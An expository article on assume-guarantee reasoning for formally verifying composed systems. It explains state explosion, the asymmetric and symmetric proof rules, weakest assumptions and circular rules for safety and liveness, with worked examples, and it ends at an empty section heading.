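# Assume-guarantee reasoning and the cost of verifying composed systems

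## Why does it cost so much to check a combination of verified parts?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a formal verification method for proving mathematically that a system of interacting parts meets its specification. An engineer proves a property of each part separately, under a stated assumption about how the other parts behave, and then proves that the other parts do behave that way. Researchers developed the method in the early 1980s while working on programs that run in parallel. It has since been applied to hardware, to the control software of an experimental Mars rover, and more recently to robots whose parts are learned policies.

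Such a method is useful because verifying ten parts separately does not verify the machine they make up, and checking the whole machine can take many orders of magnitude more work than the ten separate checks combined. Some of the extra work comes from the number of cases to check, and some comes from the parts' influence on one another. To explain either, we need to define a part.

### Components, traces and properties

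The usual model of a component in a composed system is a labelled transition system, which has a finite set of states (one of them the initial state), a set of observable actions called the alphabet, and a set of transitions, each leading from one state to another under some action. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of a communication channel with two components, Input and Output, each with three states. Input accepts an item (*input*), passes it on (*send*) and waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*) before returning to its initial state. Output starts with *send*, emits the item (*output*), then performs *ack* and starts again.

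A run is a path through the states that begins at the initial state, and a trace is the sequence of observable actions along it. For example, "*input*, *send*" is a trace of Input. A component may also take internal steps, which other components cannot observe and traces leave out.

Parallel composition, written M₁ ∥ M₂, turns two components into one larger transition system. A state of the composition is a pair, one state from each component. If an action belongs to both alphabets, it can happen only when both components are ready for it, and then both move together. Any other action moves one component and leaves the other where it was. In the channel, *send* and *ack* synchronise in this way, while *input* and *output* interleave. There are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, but the system reaches only four of them, because the synchronised actions force it round a single loop: *input*, *send*,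 *output*, *ack*. Two components of the same size with no action in common could wander through all nine. (Models of clocked circuits often follow a different convention, in which every component takes a step at every tick.)

The properties one might want to prove of such a system fall into two classes, which Lamport (1977) named safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for instance that the channel never produces an output without an earlier matching input. Any violation shows up at an identifiable step of a finite run. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that every input eventually leads to an output. No finite run can refute this, since the output might still come. The two also differ in what they require of the scheduler. Lamport's example is a producer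 that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. If the scheduler always runs the producer and never the consumer, no safety property is violated, but a proof that messages eventually arrive has to exclude such schedules.

Model checking automatically decides whether a finite model has a property. To check a safety property, an engineer writes it as a small transition system whose traces are exactly the acceptable ones. The tool adds an error state and, at each point where the property forbids an action, a transition on that action into the error state. It then composes the result with the system and searches every reachable state of the composition. If the search reaches the error state, the path to it is a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. If the search finishes without reaching it, the property holds in all runs, which no amount of testing could establish.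 Checking the whole composed system at once in this way is called monolithic verification.

### Two kinds of growth

A model checker has to examine every state of a system, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. Ten components with 100 states each have 1,000 states in total when checked separately. Composed in parallel, they have up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, and an eleventh component of the same size would multiply that by 100. A tool that examined a billion states a second would need more than 3,000 years to check 10²⁰ states. An explicit search also has to store the states it has visited, which would take 100 million terabytes at one byte per state. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) regard this memory requirement as prohibitive for most realistic systems.

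The figure is an upper limit. The channel reached only four of its nine states, and components that synchronise often may also stay far below the limit. Symbolic model checking can search a large space without listing every state. It represents a whole set of states by one logical formula, stored in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. With three yes-or-no variables, the formula "the first variable is true" stands for four of the eight possible states. With 300 variables, the same formula stands for half of the 2³⁰⁰ possible states. *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) reports that such methods had verified systems with as many as 10¹²⁰ states, and lists parts of two industrial bus standards, a robotics system and an aircraft controller among the successes. But the diagrams can grow exponentially with the size of the system's description.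 Berezin and colleagues name the parallel composition of interacting processes as the primary cause of the state explosion, and they find that the explosion affects symbolic tools too, though less severely than tools that list states one by one.

So far, this section has considered a single composed system. When someone wants to combine a stock of parts freely, the number of possible systems also grows. In robotics, a skill is a learned policy (a rule that selects an action in each situation) for one subtask, together with a set of states from which it may start and a set in which it should end. Suppose a robot has 50 skills and a task calls for six of them in a row, with repetitions allowed. There are 50⁶ = 15,625,000,000 such sequences, and checking them all at one second each would take about 495 years. Teaching the robot one more skill would add almost two billion sequences.

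Checking combinations takes so much work because there are too many sequences of skills, although each one is trivial to check. State explosion is not the cause, because only one skill runs at a time and the state counts add instead of multiplying. If 100 states are enough to model each skill, a sequence of six has around 600.

These two kinds of growth are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. Suppose a better model checker verifies each sequence in a millisecond instead of a second. The 495 years shrink to about six months, but sequences of eight skills are 2,500 times as numerous as sequences of six, so checking all of those would still take more than a thousand years. Conversely, an engineer might show that only a handful of combinations will ever occur in practice, but any one of them could still consist of ten components running in parallel with 10²⁰ joint states.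 Assume-guarantee reasoning can help with both problems. It can keep each check small by leaving out most of the system, and it can make a proof about a component reusable when the component's neighbours change. Evidence that it keeps checks small does not show that its proofs can be reused.

### Why separate proofs do not add up

Checking the ten components separately would involve only 1,000 states, but the system could be incorrect even if every component passed, because each component's behavior depends on the components it interacts with.

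Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer illustrate the point in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* with a program called Writer that updates a shared variable. Writer acquires a lock that only one party can hold at a time, enters its critical section (the code that updates the variable), leaves that section and releases the lock. The property to prove is that Writer and whatever runs beside it are never in their critical sections at the same time.

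The property holds when Writer runs beside a partner that also takes the lock before entering its critical section, because the partner cannot acquire the lock while Writer has it. If the partner instead enters without taking the lock, the property can fail in three steps: Writer acquires the lock, Writer enters its critical section, and the partner enters its own. Writer's code has not changed, and a programmer who checked it line by line would find no mistake. The new partner also behaves correctly when it runs alone, since a single program cannot collide with itself. The fault is in the combination, because the proof of Writer relied on the unstated condition that other programs take the lock before they enter.

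The environment of a component is everything it interacts with, including the other components. The interface consists of the actions, variables or signals through which the component and its environment affect each other. In the example, these are the partner's actions of acquiring and releasing the lock and entering and leaving its critical section. An assumption is a statement about the environment's behavior that the component's proof relies on. A guarantee is a property that the component provably has whenever the assumption holds. In the example, the assumption is that the environment enters its critical section only while it holds the lock, and the guarantee is that the two critical sections never overlap. A contract is an assumption and a guarantee stated together, without reference to the component's implementation. The verifier must then discharge the assumption, which means proving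 that the actual environment satisfies it. The undisciplined partner does not satisfy it, and the verifier can discover this before composing the two programs.

Requiring each component to be correct in every environment would avoid the need for assumptions, and this is the default in model checking. The tool pairs the component with the most general environment, which may perform any action of the interface in any order. A proof of this kind holds whatever the component is combined with, but few interesting properties can be proved this way. Writer, for example, fails under the most general environment although it uses the lock perfectly. Giannakopoulou and colleagues consider such verdicts overly pessimistic for components that will only ever run in particular environments. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes the more general point that no system behaves as its designers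 intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Some restriction on the environment is therefore unavoidable, whether or not anyone states it and checks it.

Learned skills raise the same difficulty when one hands over to the next. Suppose a robot has one skill for picking up a cup and another for filling it. Engineers have shown that the first always ends with the cup in the gripper, and that the second always fills a cup that the gripper holds upright. Both results are correct, but the robot can still pour water on the floor because the first result doesn't guarantee that the cup is upright. For skills that run in sequence, the interface is the state of the world when one skill ends and the next begins, and the second skill's assumption is a condition on that state.

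### Where the idea came from

The practice of attaching conditions to a piece of program goes back to *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969). In Hoare's notation, P{Q}R means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. The precondition P resembles an assumption, and the postcondition R resembles a guarantee. Such statements can be chained, because the postcondition of one program can serve as the precondition of the next. However, they describe only the states before and after a program runs. That is enough for a program that runs in isolation, where a variable keeps its value until the program itself changes it. When several programs share variables, another program may change the value partway through the run.

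In the 1970s the standard approach was to prove each program first and then check for interference. Susan Owicki and David Gries published one such method in 1976, and Lamport published another the following year. In his producer and consumer example, Lamport attaches an assertion to each point in each program and shows that every program, taken alone, moves from true assertions to true assertions. He warns that this does not prove the pair correct, because a step of the producer might falsify an assertion on which the consumer is relying. A second round of proof must therefore show that the steps of each program keep the other's assertions true. Lamport reduced this work by showing that only the steps able to change an assertion's truth need checking, and he held that a programmer could design the proof and the program together, refining both step by step.

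In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Jones objected to developing software with methods such as Owicki and Gries's, which prove the parts of a completed program correct one by one and only then show that the proofs do not interfere. If that last check fails, it can reveal that an early decision was wrong after months of work have gone into building on it. Jones therefore put limits on interference into the specification. Besides its pre- and postcondition, each program gets a rely-condition, which limits the changes that other programs may make to the shared variables while it runs, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes that the program itself may make. For instance, a rely-condition might state that other programs may lower a certain counter but never raise it. Each programmer can then work from the specification alone. Jones acknowledged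 that the method had so far worked only for a narrow class of problems and did not yet handle deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever.

Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy had arrived at a similar division in 1981 for processes that share no variables and communicate only by messages. Their assumption constrains the messages a process receives, and their guarantee constrains the messages it sends. *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (Pnueli, 1984) extended the idea to temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually" that can express both safety and liveness. The now common triple notation, which places a component between its assumption and its guarantee, belongs to this line of work.

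These methods were for people writing proofs. Model checking had developed as an automatic technique for whole systems, where state explosion was most severe. In *Compositional model checking*, Clarke, Long and McMillan (1989) combined the two approaches. They too started from the observation that a property of one component often fails to carry over to the full system. They composed the component with an interface process, a model of its environment that is typically much simpler than the environment itself, and checked the property on that small composition. Under the conditions of their framework, the result then holds for the whole system, without anyone building the global state space. Avoiding that construction depends on having a suitable model of the environment. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the assumption serves as this model, and as late as 1998 Berezin and colleagues still classed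 the technique as manual because the user had to work out the assumptions.

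## How does an assume-guarantee proof work?

Each step of an assume-guarantee proof is a statement about one part of the system, written as a triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is the component, A is its assumption, and P is the property to be proved. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Păsăreanu and colleagues require that, for every environment E, if E ∥ M satisfies A, then it also satisfies P. When M needs no assumption, the triple is written ⟨true⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that M satisfies P in any environment.

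A triple remains true even if the environment breaks A, but it then doesn't establish whether P holds. The assumptions are often simple rules about the order of events. *Automated Compositional Verification* (Păsăreanu, 2012) gives as examples the rules that a program must open a file before closing it and that a spacecraft must jettison its launch abort system before starting a docking manoeuvre.

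### Checking a triple

The definition covers infinitely many environments, so a tool cannot try them one by one. If A and P are both safety properties, a single search is enough. The tool composes A, M and the error automaton of P, which is P with the added error state, and looks for a path to that state. The triple is true exactly when no such path exists. A can take the place of every environment that obeys it because composing A with M removes exactly the runs in which the environment does something A forbids.

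The search finds a path to the error state exactly when the triple is false. If it finds such a path, consider an environment that performs only the path's actions in A's alphabet. This environment obeys A, yet M can follow the path and break P, so the triple is false. Conversely, if the triple is false, some environment obeys A but breaks P together with M. Once we drop the actions that none of A, M and the error automaton mentions, the run in which P fails is a path to the error state in their composition, so the search finds it.

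The same transition system can serve as an assumption in one check, where it blocks the actions it forbids, and as a property in another, where it turns those actions into errors. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) uses both roles, and the simplest proof rule uses a single transition system, A, once in each role.

### The two-component rule

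To prove P for a system of two components, M₁ and M₂, it is enough to establish two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

The conclusion is ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩. In words, if M₁ satisfies P under the assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then the composition satisfies P. This rule is called ASYM, for asymmetric, because only M₁ has an assumption.

A rule is sound if its conclusion holds whenever its premises do. Suppose both premises hold, but some run of M₁ ∥ M₂ violates P. M₂'s share of that run is a trace of M₂, so A allows it by premise 2. M₁ and A can then perform the same run together and violate P, which contradicts premise 1. The argument works because a component running beside another can do only what it could already do alone. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the rule for communicating programs in essentially this way.

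A rule is complete if it can prove every true conclusion, which here means that a suitable A exists whenever M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P. M₂ itself is always a suitable A. With that choice, premise 2 only requires M₂ to behave like M₂, and premise 1 requires M₁ ∥ M₂ to satisfy P. Premise 1 is then the monolithic check the method was supposed to avoid, so completeness guarantees that a proof exists but not that it takes less computation.

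Whether the proof saves work depends on the size of A. Suppose M₁ has 1,000 states, M₂ has a million, and P has two states plus the error state. If M₂ itself is used as the assumption, the search for premise 1 covers up to three billion combinations. With a ten-state assumption, it covers at most 30,000. Premise 2 adds at most 11 million, because the tool combines M₂ with only the ten states of A and an error state. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) therefore requires A to be much smaller than M₂ while still reflecting M₂'s behavior, and restrictive enough for M₁ to satisfy P.

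The same dependence appears in quite different uses of the method. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) uses assume-guarantee rules to verify what a coalition of agents can bring about. For many systems, one can find assumptions exponentially smaller than the full model, which exponentially reduces the computation needed for verification, but this advantage disappears as the assumptions grow.

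### A proof for the channel

The communication channel of Păsăreanu and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. Input repeats *input*, *send*, *ack*, and Output repeats *send*, *output*, *ack*. The property Order requires *input* and *output* to alternate, starting with *input*. Of its two states, state 0 allows only *input*, which leads to state 1, and state 1 allows only *output*, which leads back to state 0. Its error automaton adds transitions to the error state on *output* from state 0 and on *input* from state 1.

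Let M₁ be Input and M₂ be Output. Input takes no part in the action *output*, so under the most general environment *output* can happen at any time. Giannakopoulou shows in *Automating Compositional Verification* that Order can then fail in two ways. An *output* can come before any *input*, or a second *output* can follow the sequence *input*, *send*, *output*. The real Output does neither, so an assumption should be able to exclude both.

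The assumption may mention the actions in the interface alphabet, which are those that Output shares with Input or with the property: *send*, *output* and *ack*. A first attempt might be an assumption with one state that always allows *send* and *ack* and never allows *output*. It removes both failures, but it is too weak to make premise 1 true, because the run *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input* is still possible and has two inputs with no output between them. It is also too strong for premise 2, because it forbids *output*, which Output performs.

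An assumption A with two states is enough:

- In state 0, *ack* leaves A where it is, *send* leads to state 1, and A forbids *output*.
- In state 1, *output* and *send* both lead back to state 0, and A forbids *ack*.

So an *output* can occur only directly after a *send* that put A in state 1, and an *ack* cannot occur while A is in that state. The second *send* does no harm here because Input never performs *send* twice without an *ack* in between. A person would probably have left the second *send* out, but Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained A from a learning algorithm.

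Premise 1 is ⟨A⟩ Input ⟨Order⟩. The tool composes A, Input and the error automaton of Order, and the search reaches four combinations of states:

| A | Input | Order | Only possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *input* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *send* |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | *output* |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | *ack*, which leads back to the first row |

In the first row, A blocks the premature *output*. In the third, Input can perform *ack* but A cannot, which removes the run that ruled out the one-state assumption. In the last, A blocks the repeated *output*. The error state is unreachable, so the premise holds.

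Premise 2 is ⟨true⟩ Output ⟨A⟩. A is now the property being checked, so *output* in A's state 0 or *ack* in its state 1 leads to an error. Output first performs *send*, which moves A to state 1. It then performs *output*, which A allows in state 1 and which returns A to state 0. Finally, it performs *ack*, which A allows in state 0, and both Output and A are back in their initial states. The search finds three combinations of states and no error. Both premises hold, so the channel satisfies Order.

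The method does not reduce the work for a system this small. The two checks visit seven combinations in total, while a monolithic search of Input, Output and Order visits four. A has two states and Output has three, and that reduction is too small to make up for the second search.

### The weakest assumption

Suppose an engineer replaces Output with a variant, Output′, that may accept several *send* actions before it performs *output*. Output′ violates A because it can perform *output* after two *send* actions, when A is back in state 0 and does not allow it. The channel still works, though, because Input never sends twice in a row. A is sufficient for Order but not necessary, so a component that violates A may still be acceptable.

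The weakest assumption does not have this defect. For a component M₁, a property P and a given interface, it is the assumption A_w that an environment M₂ satisfies if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P, where M₂ can be any environment that interacts with M₁ through that interface. Giannakopoulou and colleagues proved that their method generates such an assumption.

The weakest assumption, A_w, forbids exactly the sequences of interface actions along which M₁ could reach the error state, so M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P whenever M₂ satisfies A_w. If M₂ can perform a forbidden sequence, then M₁ has a matching run that ends in a violation. The two runs agree on every shared action, so they combine into a run of M₁ ∥ M₂ that breaks P. Checking M₂ against A_w therefore determines whether the composed system satisfies P. If M₂ fails a stronger assumption such as A, the system may still satisfy P.

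For Input and Order, the weakest assumption has four states. At the start, it forbids *output*. After *send*, it forbids *ack*, because Input could then perform a second *input* on its own, which would violate Order and which the environment could not prevent. After *output* follows *send*, the assumption forbids another *output* until an *ack* returns it to the start. Any remaining action, such as a second *send*, leads to a fourth state that allows everything, because Input cannot take part in that action, so neither it nor anything after it can happen in the composed system. Output′ satisfies this assumption, so the proof also works for Output′.

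The weakest assumption is the most permissive one, but not necessarily the smallest. Here it has twice as many states as A, and more than Output itself. A stronger assumption may reduce the computation needed for the proof when M₂ is known and fixed. But if M₂ is likely to change, the weakest assumption is useful because premise 1 continues to hold and every acceptable replacement satisfies premise 2.

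A weakest assumption may also be hard to recognise. Giannakopoulou and colleagues generated one for a component of the control software of K9, an experimental NASA rover, to check that the component and its environment never access a shared variable in conflicting ways. They expected the assumption to require the environment to hold a lock whenever it used the variable, but the 12-state result was weaker. While the environment holds the lock, only the environment can change the variable, so it can never read a value other than the one it last wrote. The assumption did not restrict what the environment would do after reading such an impossible value. One step in computing a weakest assumption also takes exponential time in the worst case.

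### More than two components

With more than two components, M₂ can stand for everything except M₁, but premise 2 then becomes a monolithic check of almost the whole system. For ten components of 100 states each, that check would involve up to 10¹⁸ joint states. The solution is to treat the assumption about M₁'s environment as a property to prove about the remaining components, and to apply the rule again.

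Păsăreanu works this out for a model of software from the Mars Exploration Rover in which five user threads, U₁ to U₅, compete for resources. The threads send requests to an arbiter, ARB, which grants or denies them. The property P is that incompatible activities, such as driving and taking a picture, never happen at the same time. The proof needs five assumptions and six checks:

- ⟨A₁⟩ U₁ ⟨P⟩
- ⟨A₂⟩ U₂ ⟨A₁⟩
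- ⟨A₃⟩ U₃ ⟨A₂⟩
- ⟨A₄⟩ U₄ ⟨A₃⟩
- ⟨A₅⟩ U₅ ⟨A₄⟩
- ⟨true⟩ ARB ⟨A₅⟩

The proof works from the bottom up, and each check involves only one component. The arbiter satisfies A₅, so U₅ and the arbiter together satisfy A₄. Adding U₄ gives a system that satisfies A₃, and so on until all six components together satisfy P.

If the assumptions stay small, the checks cover far fewer states than the whole system can have. In the earlier example of ten components with 100 states each, if P and every assumption have at most ten states, each check covers at most 10 × 100 × 11 = 11,000 combinations. The ten checks together cover at most 110,000, compared with up to 10²⁰ joint states for the whole system.

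However, the rule does not guarantee that the assumptions stay that small. A₁ describes what U₁ needs from the other five components. A₂ has to express the part of A₁ that U₂ does not provide, plus anything U₂ needs in order to provide its part. Giannakopoulou and colleagues warn that assumptions may grow from step to step, a problem known as property explosion. If A₁ for the ten components were the composition of the other nine, it could have 10¹⁸ states.

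### The symmetric rule

Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, found the asymmetry of the basic rule unsatisfactory and looked for a rule that gives each component its own assumption. An obvious candidate is unsound. It requires that M₁ satisfy P under A₁, that M₂ satisfy P under A₂, and that P imply both assumptions, which is meant to discharge them.

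Their counterexample uses two copies of one process. The process may start with action *a* or with action *b*, then performs the other action and returns to its start. P requires *a* and *b* to alternate with *a* first, and P also serves as both assumptions. Each copy satisfies P when its environment does, and P implies itself, so every premise holds. But the two copies share both actions and can do together whatever one can do alone, including starting with *b*. The two assumptions exclude the same bad behavior, and neither component prevents it. (Some rules in which components rely on one another's guarantees are sound, but they need further conditions.)

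Barringer and colleagues repaired the rule by looking at what the assumptions exclude. The complement of an assumption A, written coA, is an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences A rejects. The symmetric rule for two components has three premises:

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩
3. L(coA₁ ∥ coA₂) ⊆ L(P)

L stands for the set of sequences an automaton accepts, so premise 3 means that every sequence that both assumptions reject must satisfy P. The conclusion is again that M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P. The assumptions may include only actions that the components share or that occur in P.

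To show that the rule is sound, suppose that a run of M₁ ∥ M₂ violates P. M₁ can perform its share of the run, so A₁ must reject the run, or else M₁ would violate P under A₁. By the same reasoning about M₂, A₂ must reject it too. But by premise 3, any run that both assumptions reject satisfies P, which is a contradiction. In the counterexample, both assumptions reject the sequence *b*, which violates P, so premise 3 fails as it should. The original rule was stricter and did not allow both assumptions to reject the same sequence. Barringer and colleagues relaxed this because assumptions can be stricter than necessary and may both reject a harmless sequence.

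The rule is also complete, and the proof uses the weakest assumptions of both components. If both assumptions reject a sequence that violates P, then each component has a run that matches the sequence, and the two runs combine into a violation by the whole system. So if the system satisfies P, no such sequence exists and premise 3 holds. In the channel example, suppose we write each weakest assumption over all four actions. The sequence *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input* violates Order, and Input's assumption rejects it because Input could perform it. Output's assumption accepts it because Output never performs *ack* before *output*, which prevents the violation.

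Păsăreanu and colleagues extend the symmetric rule to n components by giving each one its own assumption and the same property P. No assumption has to serve as the property of another component, so requirements do not accumulate from one component to the next, but the last premise composes the complements of all n assumptions at once. If ten assumptions have ten states each, every complement may have 11 states, and their composition may have up to 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. State explosion can thus return among the assumptions, even though no single search combines the components. In their experiments, the asymmetric rule was more effective than the symmetric one, and its recursive form worked best for systems of more than two components.

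## When may components rely on one another's guarantees?

In the proof for the rover software, the arbiter met its requirement without any assumption, and the rest of the chain depended on it. Many systems have no such component. In a processor with several execution units, an instruction in one unit may need a result from a second unit, and a later instruction in the second may need one from the first. To prove that either unit delivers its results, an engineer has to assume that the other does. A circular rule is a proof rule that permits such mutual assumptions.

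The argument is invalid in its crudest form, which is that C satisfies its guarantee if D does, D satisfies its guarantee if C does, and therefore both guarantees hold. The statements "if p then q" and "if q then p" imply only that p and q are both true or both false. The conclusion is nevertheless correct for some systems, for a reason that involves time.

### Three small systems

Suppose component C outputs c, component D outputs d, and each reads the other's output. Time passes in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on.

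Suppose first that both outputs start at 0 and that each component then copies the other's previous output, so that c(t+1) = d(t) and d(t+1) = c(t). C guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and D guarantees that d is always 0 if c is always 0. The circular conclusion that both outputs are always 0 is correct here. Both are 0 at step 0, and if both are 0 at step t, each component copies a 0 at step t+1, so by induction both are always 0.

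Without the delay, c(t) = d(t) and d(t) = c(t) at every step. If either output is always 0, so is the other, so each guarantee still holds under its assumption. But the equations also permit both outputs to be 1 throughout, or to be 0 for a hundred steps and then change to 1 together, so the circular conclusion that both are always 0 is false. In these cases both guarantees fail at the same step, and each triple remains true because its assumption has also failed.

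The last system restores the delay and changes the guarantees. An output of 1 means that a component has acted, and C acts only after D has acted, and D only after C. C guarantees that c eventually equals 1, assuming that d eventually equals 1. C meets this guarantee because it copies the 1 a step after it appears, and D meets the corresponding guarantee in the same way. But both outputs start at 0, so each component waits forever for the other to act. The conclusion that both outputs eventually equal 1 is therefore false, despite the delay.

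The contrast between "always 0" and "eventually 1" comes from *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995), which uses two processes that copy each other's variable, with only one process acting at a time. To break "always 0", one process would have to change its variable first, while the other was still satisfying its guarantee. A failure of "eventually 1" has no first moment, and Abadi and Lamport describe such failures as "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant".

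### One step longer

Ordinary triples are true of both the delayed and the undelayed pair, so they cannot distinguish the two, and a circular rule needs a stronger premise. In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport wrote a component's specification as "E implies M", where E is the assumption and M the guarantee, and acknowledged that composing such specifications is circular and not always valid. They later pointed out that this form is also flawed because it lets a component break its guarantee at step 5 as long as the environment breaks the assumption at step 9.

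Their replacement requires M to hold for at least one step longer than E. For every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states of a run, M must hold for the first n+1 states. If E holds throughout the run, so must M. When n = 0, M must hold in the initial state without any assumption about the environment. Misra and Chandy's 1981 method already had this form.

The rule is sound if the guarantees are safety properties. Suppose that C and D each assume the other's guarantee, and that each keeps its own guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds. If some run broke a guarantee, there would be a first step at which this happened, say with C's guarantee. D's guarantee, which C assumes, held at every earlier step, so C's guarantee must also hold at this step, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if both guarantees fail at that step.

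The delayed pair passes the stronger test because c at step t depends only on d at step t−1. The undelayed pair fails because c becomes 1 at the same step as d. The counterexample of Barringer and colleagues also fails, because each copy of their process can perform the forbidden *b* as its first action, before anything has violated the property.

Abadi and Lamport show that the extra step needs no separate proof if no single step can break both the assumption E and the guarantee M. It is then enough for M to hold as long as E does. This condition holds in models where components take turns and each step changes the outputs of only one of them. In a clocked circuit, all components move at once, so the verifier has to check that the delay exists.

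Abadi and Lamport use mutual assumptions to refine the parts of a program separately. Their example computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. A programmer replaces the first process with a more realistic one that copies b into a private variable and subtracts the copy in a later step. On its own, the new process is faulty because b might change between the copy and the subtraction. It is correct if b never changes while a is larger than b. The second process gets a similar replacement, which assumes that a never changes while b is larger than a.

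The proof then has three parts. The first two show that each new process behaves like the original under its assumption. The third shows that the original pair satisfies both assumptions, which holds because the second process changes b only when b is the larger number. No part considers the two new processes together. Each assumption is a single condition on one variable, far less than a full description of the process it stands for. With plain implications, these three parts would not suffice, because they hold trivially if every assumption and guarantee is the statement "false". Abadi and Lamport's theorem therefore uses a version of the one-step-longer condition.

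### When the guarantee is that something will happen

The execution units in a processor depend on one another for results, and the liveness property to be verified is that every instruction eventually finishes. This mutual dependence resembles that of the pair that waited forever, but *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) presents a circular rule that applies to the processor and not to that pair.

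McMillan's example is Tomasulo's algorithm, a way of executing instructions out of order. An instruction waits in a slot called a reservation station until its operands (the values it works on) arrive, and some of those values are results of other instructions. McMillan proves that a waiting instruction's operands eventually arrive and that its result is eventually delivered. The proof of each statement uses the other. An instruction waits only for instructions that entered the processor before it did, which prevents a deadlock and allows the induction to run over the times at which instructions enter.

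In McMillan's rule, every property on a circle has the form "at all times, p", but p may be a statement about the future, such as "if this station is occupied now, it will eventually be free". To prove p at time t, one may assume the other properties at all earlier times, and some of them at time t itself, as long as these same-time assumptions never form a loop. His tool, SMV, represents the proof as a graph with an arrow from each assumed property to the property it helps to prove. If the graph is finite, every cycle must contain at least one arrow with a delay of one time unit. One must then show that each p never fails at a time when its assumptions have held so far, which is a formula that a model checker can decide.

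The rule excludes the undelayed copying pair, whose two "always 0" properties would form a cycle with no delay. It also excludes the pair that waits forever. Let p be "c will eventually equal 1" and q be "d will eventually equal 1". At least one of the arrows between p and q needs a delay, so at least one of the two must hold at time 0 without assuming the other, but neither does. In the processor, the corresponding step succeeds because the earliest instructions have nothing to wait for.

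McMillan proved liveness for any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units. The proof reduced to five model-checking problems with at most 20 state variables each, which took 3.2 seconds in total on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The problems were this small partly because of the circular rule, and partly because McMillan considered one producing station, one consuming station and one register at a time and used symmetry to reduce the resulting cases to two. The proof also assumes that the design's arbiters are fair. The soundness of circular rules is easy to get wrong, and Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, checked one of McMillan's rules with the PVS theorem prover.

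### True properties that a circular rule cannot prove

McMillan's rule is sound but not complete. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show this in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* with an example of two jugglers who start with a token in each hand. At every step, each juggler moves the token in their left hand to their right hand and throws the token in their right hand to the other juggler's left hand, so all four hands are always full. The property to prove is that both left hands are always full.

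In the proof for the first juggler, the rule permits only the assumption that the second juggler's left hand has been full so far. But the next token comes from the second juggler's right hand, which the assumption does not cover. If that hand were empty, the first juggler's left hand would be empty one step later. The premise is therefore false under every choice of order or delay, even though the property is true.

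The remedy, familiar from proofs by induction, is to prove more than the goal. If the jugglers also guarantee that their right hands are full, the proof succeeds. Namjoshi and Trefler designed a rule that allows such additions. Let g₁ and g₂ be the properties to prove of components M₁ and M₂, and let h₁ and h₂ be auxiliary assertions of the verifier's choice. The premise for M₁ is that if g₂ and h₂ have held at all earlier steps, then h₁ holds now, and if h₂ also holds now, so does g₁. The premise for M₂ is the same with the indices swapped. For the jugglers, h₁ is the assertion that the first juggler's right hand is full, and h₂ is the same assertion about the second juggler.

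This rule is sound and complete for all properties expressible in linear temporal logic, including liveness properties. When the proof assumes nothing further about the surroundings, the auxiliary assertions need to mention only variables that the components share. As with the basic two-component rule, completeness does not guarantee a small proof. In one version of the completeness argument, h₁ describes everything M₁ can do at its interface, and this description may be no simpler than M₁.

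Namjoshi and Trefler also show that Abadi and Lamport's rule is incomplete, even though it lets the verifier choose assumptions. In their counterexample, one component needs to rely on a variable becoming true again and again. Abadi and Lamport's rule cannot supply that assumption because it derives assumptions only from the safety part of the guarantees.

Maier proved a more general limit in 2003, showing that forward rules cannot be both sound and complete. Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, explains this theorem by distinguishing forward from backward reasoning. Forward reasoning starts from the knowledge that each component guarantees certain properties if other properties hold, and infers that the system has all the guaranteed properties. Backward reasoning starts from the property to be proved and works out which subgoals would establish it.

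McMillan's rule is a forward rule and the rule with auxiliary assertions is a backward one, so the two results do not conflict. The second was not a response to the first, since Namjoshi and Trefler had published an initial version in 2000. The theorem matters to anyone who hopes to write contracts once and combine them later. True contracts may not be enough to derive a true property of the combination, just as contracts about left hands were not enough for the jugglers. Someone would then have to prove something new about the components.

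Namjoshi and Trefler also give mechanical translations, in both directions, between proofs that use their circular rule and proofs that use a non-circular one, so circularity is less essential than it looks. In the delayed copying pair, for example, C guarantees without any assumption that c stays 0 for at least one step longer than d does. Assuming this, D guarantees that both outputs are always 0. The proof is no longer circular, but the second check now includes the induction on time, and the assumption now relates the two outputs. In practice, a circular rule may allow smaller assumptions.

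### Finding both assumptions automatically

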